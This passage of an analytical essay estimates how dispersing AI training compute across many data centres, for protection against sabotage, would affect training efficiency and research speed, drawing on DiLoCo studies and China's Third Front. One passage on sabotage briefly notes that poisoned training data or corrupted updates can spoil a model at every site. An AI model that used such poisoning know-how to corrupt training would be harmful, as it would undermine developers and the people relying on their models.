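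| --- | --- | --- |
| Large training run, ordinary method | A gradient as big as the model | Every step |
| Large training run, low-communication method | The same, often compressed | Every few dozen to few hundred steps |
| Reinforcement learning | New copies of the model one way, scored attempts the other | Every few steps, usually without waiting |
| Small experiment | Code, data and results | At the start and end |
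| Serving users | Questions and answers, and now and then a new model | Constantly, but in tiny amounts |

### The cost of one exchange

Suppose a model has one trillion parameters and each takes up two bytes. Its gradient is then two terabytes, or 16 terabits. A link that carries 10 terabits a second needs 1.6 seconds to send it from one site to another, and a link that carries 100 gigabits a second needs 160 seconds. If each step takes 10 seconds of computing, the run takes this much longer than it would at a single site:

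| Link between the sites | Exchange after every step | Exchange after every 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 terabits a second | 16% longer | 0.16% longer |
| 100 gigabits a second | 17 times as long | 16% longer |

Ordinary training is impractical over the slow link because the chips would wait 160 seconds after every 10 seconds of work. If the sites exchange results only every 100 steps, the chips wait 160 seconds after every 1,000 seconds of work, about the same share of time as they would over the fast link with an exchange at every step.

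The example assumes two sites, no compression and chips that stop computing during an exchange. Compressing each number from 16 bits to four would cut the slow link's delay from 16 per cent to 4. If the chips could keep computing during the exchange, they might never have to wait, since the link would be busy for only 160 of every 1,000 seconds. Adding sites lengthens the delay. In a common method, where sites pass results around a ring, each link carries 1.8 times as much data with ten sites as with two, but never twice as much, however many sites join.

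Distance itself hardly matters. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through fibre, or about 0.05% of a 10-second training step. A high-bandwidth link between distant cities is therefore much better than a low-bandwidth one between neighbouring towns.

### Training with fewer exchanges

When sites exchange results only every 100 steps, their copies of the model drift apart in between. Simply averaging copies that have drifted can give a worse model. Douillard and colleagues designed DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", to limit the damage. It works like this:

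1. Every site starts with the same parameters, θ.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for H steps, on its own share of the text.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the old ones. Site m gets the difference Δ<sub>m</sub>.
4. The M sites average their differences: Δ = (Δ<sub>1</sub> + … + Δ<sub>M</sub>) / M.
5. A second optimiser uses Δ to update θ. It also has momentum, meaning that it carries on partly in the direction of earlier updates.
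6. Every site takes the new θ and starts again.

In the main 2023 experiment, eight groups of chips trained a model of 150 million parameters and exchanged results every 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Ordinary training reached 15.30 with the same compute and time, and 14.72 with eight times as many steps taken one after another.

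The same paper suggests that using many sites may bring little benefit. Going from eight groups to 64 gave the run eight times as much compute, but perplexity improved only from 15.02 to 14.96. The model may have been too small to make use of that much more text.

The original method still sent the whole update at once, so it needed a high-bandwidth link that stood idle between exchanges. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the sites send one part of the model at a time, keep training while it travels, and compress each number to four bits.

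In simulations of this method, links of 1 to 5 gigabits a second were enough for models of 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters to spend 95 per cent of the time computing. Ordinary training needed 100, 200 and 300 gigabits a second respectively. Larger models don't need much faster links with this method because each of their training steps takes longer, which leaves more time to exchange data.

The drop in quality depends mainly on the number of sites. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 2.4 billion parameters with one, two, four and eight copies, then tested up to four copies at 4 and 10 billion parameters. They measured loss, which, like perplexity, is lower for better models.

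Google's engineers later stopped making the sites wait for one another. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a method in which a central program merges whatever updates have arrived, and slow or broken groups catch up later. The team compared the models' scores on standard tests of text and images.

| Study | Parameters | Copies | Steps between exchanges | Compared with ordinary training |
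| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Douillard and colleagues, 2023 | 150 million | 8 | 500 | Perplexity 15.02 against 15.30 |
| Charles and colleagues, 2025 | 10 billion | 2 | 30 | Loss 0.19% lower |
| Charles and colleagues, 2025 | 10 billion | 4 | 30 | Loss 0.29% higher |
| Charles and colleagues, 2025 | 2.4 billion | 8 | 30 | Loss 1.1% higher |
| Decoupled DiLoCo team, 2026 | 9 billion | 8 | 24 | Text 68.0 against 67.8; images 55.3 against 56.2 |
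| Decoupled DiLoCo team, 2026 | 2 billion | 16 | 24 | Text 54.5 against 55.1; images 33.6 against 38.2 |

Loss falls very slowly as models grow. Charles and colleagues fitted a formula to ordinary training in which loss is proportional to N<sup>−0.0953</sup>, where N is the number of parameters, so making up a 1.1 per cent higher loss takes a model about 12 per cent larger. They also trained larger models on proportionally more text, so compute grows with N², and the larger model needs about 25 per cent more compute. The same calculation gives about 6 per cent more compute for four copies at 10 billion parameters.

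Epoch AI draws a gloomier conclusion from the same study, estimating that training with eight copies takes 1.5 times the compute. Another of the study's formulas, in which the percentage penalty is the same for models of every size, gives a similar figure. In the experiments the penalty for eight copies shrank from 3.9 per cent at 35 million parameters to 1.1 per cent at 2.4 billion, so 1.5 is probably too high for large models. But the penalty for four copies had stopped shrinking by 10 billion parameters, so we can't assume that the penalty will vanish.

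The Google scores look much better, but they are too imprecise to show whether the penalty is zero or 25 per cent. When the Decoupled DiLoCo team trained a 2-billion-parameter model by the ordinary method on ten times as much text, its average text score rose by 6.7 points. At that rate, 25 per cent more compute would raise the score by about two thirds of a point, and gaps of that size in either direction appear throughout the team's results. The drop in the image score with 16 copies is larger and so harder to dismiss, though the team expects larger models and more training text to reduce it.

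Low-communication training can also save time. Charles and colleagues found that it works well with larger batches, so a run can use more chips at once and take fewer steps in sequence. In Google's simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, ordinary training achieved 58 per cent of the possible useful work, and training in eight independent groups achieved 88 per cent. A developer could also divide the chips on a single campus into eight groups, so neither advantage makes up for the drawbacks of distance.

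Engineers are still reducing the time spent waiting. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) lets the copies match approximately instead of exactly, and reports large gains in the share of time spent computing, with learning comparable or close to DiLoCo's. But the largest model in the table has 10 billion parameters, while Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model whose training details Epoch AI knew, has 2 trillion. Nobody has published a test showing that the penalty stays small for a model 200 times larger.

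### Training across real distances

Most of those experiments measured learning on separate groups of chips but only calculated the delays. In one test, though, Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model on eight groups of chips spread across four US regions. Training ran about as fast as it did with all eight groups in one data centre. Ordinary training over the same links was more than 10 to 20 times slower. The team calls this comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a large run would install more bandwidth in advance.

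Epoch AI analysed a hypothetical training run split across 23 data centres beside gas power plants in the eastern United States. Together, the sites would use 10 gigawatts, about as much as all of NVIDIA's AI chips used at the end of 2024. A fibre ring 4,800 kilometres long would connect them, and they would train a model of 72 trillion parameters by the ordinary method, exchanging data after every step.

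Each step would take about 5 seconds. If the delay were kept below 5 per cent, a run that took 100 days at one site would take at most 105. Each exchange would then have to finish in a quarter of a second, which would require links of 6,000 terabits a second, 30 times the capacity of the MAREA cable under the Atlantic. The network would still cost only about $410 million, compared with $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the chips.

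This is a calculation, not a test, and it assumes that each site already runs smoothly. But it shows that a rich developer may not need low-communication training. If the developer can lay enough fibre, it can keep the ordinary method and avoid the loss of quality.

Developers have disclosed several runs across more than one site, though usually without saying how much speed they lost:

- Google trained Gemini 2.5 in several buildings, which Epoch AI suspects were close together.
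- NVIDIA tested training a model of 340 billion parameters between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.
- OpenAI confirmed that it had used several clusters for GPT-4.5, according to Glenn Lockwood's notes, *multicluster training*.

The notes also quote the Microsoft executive Scott Guthrie, who says the company's network between data centres supports up to 400 terabits of bandwidth. At 400 terabits a second, sending the 16 terabits in the earlier example would take 0.04 seconds, but the 400-terabit figure may describe the whole network and not one link. Azure's CTO, Mark Russinovich, is more cautious, and suggests in Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Azure CTO claims distribution of AI training is needed* that the sites would have to be fairly close to one another.

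Training over the ordinary internet is much harder. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports researcher Ege Erdil's view that a network of ordinary computers could hardly train a frontier model, though several small data centres might. The record so far supports him. When Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, over the internet, the computers trained for about 38 minutes between data exchanges. Each exchange took 7 minutes, which made the run 18 per cent longer. At the end of 2025, the largest such runs had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest centralised ones.

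### Fibre, power, staff and spare chips

Fibre is cheap for a large developer, as Epoch AI's estimate shows. It may be even cheaper where cable already exists, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that the United States has a large amount of unused "dark fibre". Permits are harder to get, because a route through several states needs approval in each one. Every link also adds a point of failure, and an attacker who cuts enough links can stop an ordinary training run without damaging any chips.

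A developer might get power sooner by dispersing its compute across ten medium-sized grid connections than by waiting for one very large one. American grid connections of 200 megawatts or more take over 55 months to arrange, and the largest spare capacity that Epoch AI found at any one gas plant was about 800 megawatts.

Even so, Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses, which are simpler to operate, until they can't get enough power for them. The 23 sites in its analysis are all in places with a good grid. A developer that chose sites for safety would have to give up some of that advantage.

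Extra staff would matter much less than they did in Germany's scattered aircraft plants. Suppose a developer spreads one gigawatt over a hundred sites, and each site needs two more people on duty at all times. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five employees, so the developer hires 1,000 more, who cost $150 million a year at $150,000 each. By Epoch AI's prices, a gigawatt of data centres and chips costs about $24 billion, or $4.8 billion a year if it lasts five years, so the extra staff add about 3 per cent.

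Splitting servers among many small sites also increases the total amount of spare equipment needed. If 1 per cent of servers are out of action on average, a single site with 10,000 servers might keep 120 spares (1.2 per cent), enough for a day when the number out of action is two standard deviations above the average. A site with 100 servers would need three spares for the same protection, so a hundred such sites would need 300 (3 per cent).

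Some chips will stand idle because jobs don't fit in the space left at either site. If two sites have 1,000 chips each and both are running an experiment that uses 600, then 800 chips are free, but a third experiment of the same size can't run unless it spans both sites. At sites that also serve users, an exchange between training sites can compete with the users' requests for the same equipment. *Not Every Sync Is Safe* (2026) proposes holding exchanges back until measurements show that they won't slow the service too much.

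Dispersal also makes some security problems worse. In low-communication training, every site holds a complete copy of the model, so a thief could steal it from any of ten or a hundred places. Each site also needs guards and secure rooms, and a small site can't afford as many as a large one.

Hiding the sites would help, and Epoch AI sees little advantage in very small data centres "except perhaps for concealing them". But dedicated fibre could lead an attacker to a hidden site, much as a railway could lead a bomber to a Third Front plant. The best-hidden sites would probably have to use ordinary links and accept the resulting losses.

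### Eastern Data, Western Computing

China has already been moving data centres inland. In 2022 the government launched "Eastern Data, Western Computing" (*dongshu xisuan*), a programme to build computing hubs in regions with cheap power and plenty of land. Several of the hubs are in the old Third Front region, including Guizhou, Gansu and the area around Chengdu and Chongqing.

The planners meant the west to handle storage, backup and other work that can tolerate delay, while services that need a quick response stayed near their users in the east. We can learn little about dispersal from the programme, because it gathers data centres into a few large clusters and its purpose is to save power and land rather than to survive an attack.

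Press reports have since described many of China's newer data centres as underused, including some in the west. Remoteness may be one reason, since customers may prefer a site near their own engineers. But local governments may have built more than anyone needed, or bought chips unsuitable for training large models. Only a comparison with similar sites in the east could show how much location matters, as with the Third Front's idle arms plants.

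Counting chips alone can overstate a country's AI compute. A hundred thousand chips in Guizhou add little if they are the wrong type, or if the network link to them has too little bandwidth for the work people want to do.

### How much of the compute is left

We can now estimate effective compute, the amount at one well-connected site that would do the same work as the dispersed chips. Let w be the extra time lost to waiting, as a fraction of computing time. Let c be the factor by which the run needs more compute to reach the same quality, and let i be the extra share of chips that stand idle or out of service. The fraction of compute that remains is

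E = (1 − i) / ((1 + w) × c).

The first four rows of the table are for a single large training run that uses every site. The first figure in each range is for good links and good luck, except in the rows for effective compute, where the order is reversed.

| | Two large sites | Ten medium sites | A hundred small sites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra time waiting (w) | 0–5% | 0–5% | 5–18% |
| Extra compute for the same quality (c − 1) | None | 0–57% | 0–145% |
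| Extra chips idle or out of service (i) | 1–5% | 3–10% | 5–15% |
| Effective compute for one large run | 90–99% | 55–97% | 29–90% |
| Effective compute if large runs use 30% of the chips | 94–99% | 79–97% | 68–94% |

Some of these values are based on measurements. Charles and colleagues found no loss of quality with two copies at 4 and 10 billion parameters. Google's run across four regions lost almost no time to waiting, while INTELLECT-1 lost 18 per cent. The 5 per cent comes from Epoch AI's calculation for 23 sites, and applying it to a hundred is an assumption. The figures for idle chips are all assumptions.

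The 57 and 145 per cent figures are the least certain. They come from extending Epoch AI's estimate for eight copies, on the assumption that every eightfold increase in sites multiplies the compute needed by 1.5. If the factor is 1.25, as the measured loss at 2.4 billion parameters suggests, the bottom of the range for one large run rises from 55 to 67 per cent with ten sites and from 29 to 44 per cent with a hundred. With ten sites, the true figure is probably in the upper half of the range, because a developer that could afford ten medium-sized data centres could also afford to connect them well. A hundred small sites might reach 90 per cent if each had dedicated fibre, but they would then be hard to hide.

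The last row assumes that the other 70 per cent of the chips do work that fits within a site, such as small experiments and serving users, and so lose only the idle share. The row is still somewhat pessimistic, because the penalty depends on how many sites a run has to span, and a run that needs 30 per cent of the chips could use just three of the ten sites.

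## Estimating how much dispersal would slow AI research

If dispersing a developer's chips makes them 10 per cent less productive, its research won't necessarily slow by 10 per cent. Its staff would drop their least promising experiments first, and research also depends on people and ideas. To estimate the slowdown, we need to know how strongly research depends on compute, which economists have only begun to measure. People also disagree about whether dispersal would stop a determined rival, and so whether any slowdown is worth accepting.

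### Who wants dispersal, and who doubts it

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival get far ahead. It calls the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state might begin by spying, then tamper with training or hack a cooling system, and finally fire missiles at data centres.

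They think a country could do little to prevent this. They write that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles, and that burying one would take three to five times as long as building it normally. Total spending would reach several hundred billion dollars, and a buried site would be very hard to enlarge if the project later needed ten times as many chips. They also want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, because even a rumour of fortification could alarm a rival. They recommend remote sites, but only to keep cities out of the line of fire.

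These costs are for hardening. Ten ordinary buildings need no caverns, so the objection that protection is unaffordable is much weaker against dispersal.

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have been more favourable to protecting AI infrastructure. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues, as he did in an earlier critique with two colleagues, that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He proposes that both countries promise not to attack, and that they hide, disperse, harden and duplicate parts of their AI infrastructure so that a first strike would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want a more resilient AI industry, and say that their plan is not a way to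 win the race.

Mazarr's point depends on there being hundreds of targets. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* describes an industry that is becoming more concentrated, with an 11-gigawatt site in Texas, a 7.2-gigawatt one in Montana and much of the value in a handful of fixed places. If that continues, an attacker will need far fewer missiles than Mazarr supposes.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney expect attacks to get harder. Developers might conceal data centres, train across several of them, or move a training run elsewhere after an attack. An attacker who doubts that a strike will work has less reason to risk a war. A commenter on their article, defending the paper it criticises, suggests that states might agree to keep their compute centralised so that it stays vulnerable. Under such an agreement, dispersing compute would look like preparing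 to cheat.

People disagree partly because they want different things. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, says that someone who wants the United States to race ahead should favour hardened sites and distributed training, while someone who prefers mutual vulnerability should favour remote sites that a rival can sabotage with little loss of life. He estimates a 25 per cent chance, roughly, that sabotage or the threat of it will slow AI development by at least six months. He also warns that dispersing in response to a threat could let a rival catch up, because compute is still very centralised and protecting it would take time and money.

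The first well-known attack on data centres in a war came in March 2026. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* reports that Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* instead attributes the damage in Bahrain to debris from a downed drone. The attacks did moderate damage but disrupted services from banking to shopping. That month, *When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) urged governments to prioritise geographic dispersion. According to *In wartime, megascale data centers may make way for distributed architectures*, some countries are considering smaller, scattered sites for their data.

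Those proposals mostly aim to keep ordinary services running, which is easier to do from many sites than training a large model is. They also address physical attacks, but Hendrycks and colleagues think a state would probably not need missiles to disable an AI project. Sites that train one model together run the same software and merge their updates, so a hacker who corrupts the updates at one site can spoil the model at all of them. Poisoned training data would spread the same way. Help Net Security reports research in which the number of poisoned samples needed to corrupt a model stayed nearly constant regardless of the training set's size. Splitting training across ten sites may therefore give no extra protection against hackers, even though it gives much more protection against bombs.

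### The one-off delay

When the Third Front moved an entire factory at once, production stopped until the new site had power. An AI developer could keep most of its chips running by moving them in batches. If it moved a tenth at a time and each batch was out of use for two months, the move would take 20 months, with 90 per cent of the chips running throughout. If research slowed in proportion to compute, the developer would lose two months of work, the same as if it had moved everything at once. If the 10 per cent cut in compute slowed research by only 5 per cent, it would lose about one month.

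A growing developer can disperse its compute without moving any chips, by putting new ones elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues write that investment in AI training has doubled every year for nearly a decade. If a developer's stock of chips also doubled every year and every new chip went to a dispersed site, half its compute would be dispersed after one year and seven eighths after three.

The risk is that the new sites open late. If each opened six months later than a single large campus would have, the developer's compute would stay six months behind. If its compute would otherwise double every year, the developer would have 29 per cent less than with the single campus, a bigger loss than most estimates of the loss from splitting the work. The shortfall would last until the builders caught up.

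Smaller sites might not open later, since medium-sized grid connections may be quicker to get than a very large one. For ordinary buildings, a delay of zero to about six months seems plausible. But if a normal data centre takes two years to build, the estimate by Hendrycks and colleagues implies that an underground one would take six to ten years, by which time the first chips ordered for it would be obsolete.

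### From compute to research speed

The loss formula for the Third Front's factories also works for compute. With a dispersed share s and a relative yield r, the effective compute left is 1 − s(1 − r). Research speed, compared with research at a single site, is then

speed = [1 − s(1 − r)]<sup>a</sup>.

The exponent a measures how strongly research speed depends on compute when everything else, such as the number of researchers, stays the same. If a is 1, a developer with 20 per cent less compute does research 20 per cent more slowly. If a is 0.5, research speed is proportional to the square root of compute, and if a is 0, losing compute does not slow research.

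A developer that disperses all its compute (s = 1) with r = 0.8 keeps 80 per cent of its effective compute. If a = 0.5, its research runs at √0.8, or 89.4 per cent, of its original speed, which is 10.6 per cent slower. A programme that would have taken 24 months then takes 24 / 0.894, or 26.8 months, plus any one-off delay.

| Share dispersed (s) | Relative yield (r) | Slowdown, a = 0.5 | 24 months becomes | Slowdown, a = 1 | 24 months becomes |
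| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.95 | 2.5% | 24.6 months | 5% | 25.3 months |
| 100% | 0.8 | 10.6% | 26.8 months | 20% | 30.0 months |
| 100% | 0.5 | 29.3% | 33.9 months | 50% | 48.0 months |
| 39% (the Third Front's share) | 0.5 (assumed) | 10.3% | 26.7 months | 19.5% | 29.8 months |

The bottom row combines the Third Front's dispersed share with an assumed yield. It gives nearly the same slowdown as dispersing everything at a yield of 0.8, because losing half the output of two fifths of the compute also reduces total output by about a fifth. This similarity is a coincidence and no reason to expect a 10 per cent slowdown in AI research.

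The table assumes that research would otherwise have gone at a steady pace. If compute doubles every year and a is 0.5, research speeds up as the programme goes on, so the developer can make up lost work faster near the end. The 26.8 months would then be about 26.0.

### How strongly research depends on compute

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily an AI company can replace compute with researchers' work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is large, more staff can make up for fewer chips. Extra staff are little help when σ is near zero, just as hiring more drivers doesn't help a firm that is short of lorries.

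Their two models gave opposite results. In the main one, compute and labour were strong substitutes. In the other, which accounted for frontier experiments needing more compute as AI models grow, σ was about zero. They warn that their data were limited, especially on research compute and wages.

Neither answer gives a value for a directly, but each limits what it could be. With σ near zero, a is 1 if chips are the scarce input and 0 if researchers are. Away from zero, σ matters surprisingly little for a modest loss. Suppose compute and labour contribute equally at the start and the developer then loses a fifth of its compute:

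| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Research slows by |
| --- | --- |
| 2 (easy to substitute) | 10.3% |
| 1 (the formula above with a = 0.5) | 10.6% |
| 0.5 (hard to substitute) | 11.1% |
| Close to 0, with no chips to spare | 20% |

The main uncertainty is whether research is close to the lorries-and-drivers case. If it isn't, the estimate depends mainly on how much compute contributes compared with other inputs.

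In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) give reasons to expect a large contribution from compute. They treat the compute that runs experiments and the compute that runs AI models as separate inputs to better algorithms, and note that AI companies often put a large part of their compute into experiments. But they also consider a shortage of human labour. If AI can do only some parts of research, progress may have to wait for people to do the rest, and a company could then lose some chips without slowing down much.

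Another reason for a lower value is that research teams duplicate one another's work. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), doubling research effort less than doubles the rate of progress. If a 1 per cent increase in research effort speeds up progress by 0.7 per cent, and compute accounts for 60 per cent of the effort, a is 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42. Both numbers are illustrative. The model covers AI systems doing researchers' work and leaves out bottlenecks in experiments, so it isn't enough to determine a.

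The example does suggest that a is rising. AI systems that do research also run on chips, so as they take over more of the work, compute supplies more of the total effort. If they did all of it in this example, a would rise from 0.42 to 0.7. A value of 0.5 is therefore reasonable for a company whose staff still do much of the research, and 1 is a cautious choice for one that has automated most of it. Dispersal would slow research more in five years than it would now, even if engineers could connect the sites just as well.

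### An estimate for two, ten and a hundred sites

We now put the earlier ranges for effective compute into the formula. They are based on the assumptions that large training runs use 30 per cent of the chips and that the remaining work fits within single sites.

| Sites | Effective compute | Slowdown, a = 0.5 | Slowdown, a = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two large | 94–99% | 0.5–3% | 1–6% |
| Ten medium | 79–97% | 1.5–11% | 3–21% |
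| A hundred small | 68–94% | 3–18% | 6–32% |

For ten sites with good links, effective compute is probably between 88 and 97 per cent, the upper half of its range. The slowdown is then about 2 to 6 per cent if a is 0.5 and 3 to 12 per cent if a is 1. A 24-month programme would take between ten days and three months longer, before any one-off delay.

These figures could change as the mix of work changes. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, training used to dominate spending on computing capacity, but running models and continuing research now seem to take a growing share. If much of that research consists of small experiments that fit within one site, the slowdown from dispersal will shrink.

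But if Whitfill and Wu's alternative model is right, progress depends on experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Splitting work across sites slows those experiments most, and in that model a shortage of compute also harms research most. The pessimistic values of r and a would then tend to occur together. With a at 1 and all the important work in runs that span every site, ten sites would slow research by 3 to 45 per cent and a hundred by 10 to 71 per cent. Two large sites would still slow it by no more than 10 per cent.

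A rich developer could also offset part of the penalty by buying more compute. To make up for a 5 per cent loss of effective compute, it would need 5.3 per cent more chips and everything needed to run them. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts this year's spending on compute clusters by the biggest American technology companies at about $670 billion. Making up a 5 per cent loss on all of it would cost about $35 billion. This works only if the extra chips and power are for sale, and a developer that is already buying every chip it can get will have to accept slower research.

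For a short programme, a one-off delay could easily matter more than the lasting penalty. If research ran 5 per cent slower, a programme that would have taken nine and a half years would finish six months late. A developer planning for the next two years should therefore worry more about when the new sites will open than about how well they'll work together.

### Where the Third Front is too pessimistic a guide

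Moving data costs less than moving steel parts. Railways were the biggest expense of the Third Front's south-western base, whereas fibre for a network of 23 large data centres would add less than 0.2 per cent to the cost of the buildings and chips. Once the chips are installed, energy is the only bulky thing a site needs every day. The kind of mountain road that delayed every lorry to Shiyan would delay a data centre's builders and repair crews, but it wouldn't slow training.

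Dispersed compute can also keep working after an attack that would have stopped a Third Front factory. The truck works needed all 23 of its sub-factories, since an axle shop can't make engines, but each data centre can do every kind of work, at least on a smaller scale. If an attacker destroyed three of ten equal sites, the developer would have 70 per cent of its chips left, and if a is 0.5, its research would continue at 84 per cent of its original speed. To halve the original speed, the attacker would have to destroy three quarters of the chips. The developer would need to keep copies of its models and data at several sites, which would make them easier to steal.

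AI researchers can use chips in another state without leaving their office or the colleagues they learn from. Dispersing compute therefore avoids a hidden loss that China suffered in the Third Front, when it took skilled people away from the coast because the factories needed their workers in the valleys.

A government could bring back that loss by moving the researchers too. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a proposed American "Manhattan Project" for AI as a desert compound staffed by top researchers, many of whom would have to be Chinese nationals. Some researchers would refuse to go, and security rules might keep out others. Relocating people would cause this loss even if every chip in the country stayed where it was.

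The rapid growth of compute also makes dispersal faster. Ten years of the Third Front barely changed the share of China's heavy industry that lay outside it, but a developer that doubled its chips every year could have most of them at dispersed sites within two years. If it chose a bad site, it could put the next generation of chips elsewhere, whereas China kept factories running in unsuitable valleys for decades.

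Finally, much of the Third Front's loss came from haste and Mao's politics. A company that pays market prices would notice sooner than a Chinese ministry that a site was wasting money. But it could still move too hastily by filling a building with chips before its grid connection is ready, much as the Third Front started factories before engineers had finished the designs.

### Where it is too optimistic

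Delay would matter more in an AI race than it did for the Third Front. China expected its new factories to be useful for decades, so a plant that opened a year late lost only a small part of its value unless war came in that year. In AI, the leading country may be only months ahead. Wildeford and Delaney estimate that China was about six months behind the United States up to 2025, so a delay of 2.8 months would have used up nearly half of the American lead.

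How much a slowdown would matter depends on whether it would change the gap between the two countries and whether a small lead would be decisive. If both countries feared sabotage and dispersed, they might slow down by similar amounts and leave the gap unchanged. Mazarr also expects very advanced AI to arrive through many small steps, unevenly across fields, in which case being a few months ahead would rarely be decisive. Delaney thinks a small lead could grow quickly once AI systems do the research. If he is right, even a slowdown that seems trivial over ten years could decide the outcome within a single year.

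The risk of attack could still justify the delay. Suppose an attack would set a developer back by 12 months if its compute were at one site and by four months if it were dispersed. Dispersal that delayed the developer by two months would then be worthwhile if the chance of attack were above 25 per cent, even if dispersal didn't deter anyone from attacking.

Because chips have a short life, a bad site is easier to abandon, but delays are more expensive. A chip that is useful for five years loses a tenth of its working life if it sits without power for six months, while a steelworks that runs for fifty years loses 1 per cent from the same delay. The chips for a one-gigawatt site cost about $15 billion at the prices Epoch AI used, so leaving them idle for six months would waste roughly $1.5 billion. Some Third Front plants were still worth having after taking ten years or more to reach full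 production, but a data centre that took ten years would open with chips two generations or more out of date, unless its owner had waited to order them.

Remoteness protects less than it did in 1964, when American planners doubted that aircraft carrying commandos could reach Baotou. An article in War on the Rocks cites Ukrainian strikes on Moscow and the Iranian attacks in the Gulf, and concludes that distance alone cannot keep any data centre safe. A large data centre is also hard to hide, because satellites can see its power lines and cooling equipment. Today's equivalent of a secret valley would have to be a small site among thousands of ordinary ones, and small sites have poorer links and higher overheads.

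China also tried to protect much more of the chain of production, from mines to weapons plants, whereas dispersing data centres protects only the last stage of AI production. Hendrycks and colleagues call America's dependence on Taiwan for advanced chips a critical vulnerability, and a hundred well-hidden data centres would not reduce that dependence. After an attack on the chip factories, the developer could keep using the chips it had, but it could no longer count on doubling their number every year.

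Dispersing chips also doesn't protect the people who use them. Delaney's list of possible sabotage includes assassinating leading AI researchers. If a developer disperses its chips but keeps all its staff in one city, the small group of people it would find hardest to replace may be less safe than its machines.

### Would the host regions benefit?

Data centres employ few people, so they probably won't bring most of the local gains that Fan and Zou found around Third Front plants. At Fan and Zou's ratio of about 1.6 private manufacturing jobs for each job in a large plant, a small site with 50 staff would bring only 80.

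Even that may be too many, because a data centre gives local people fewer chances to learn a trade or start a firm that supplies it. Its most valuable equipment comes from distant manufacturers, and the researchers who use it may never visit. Only a few dozen technicians would learn skills in cooling and high-voltage power that other local employers could use.

Electricity supply is the most likely lasting benefit. The Modern War Institute describes a proposed campus in rural Utah with its own gas pipeline and a nine-gigawatt power station. If the data centre closed, other industries in the region could use that power, much as parts of south-western China kept a railway after the military reason for it had gone. While the data centre was running, though, it might compete with those industries for power. Dispersal would also reduce this benefit for each region, since each of a hundred small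 sites would need only a modest addition to the existing grid.
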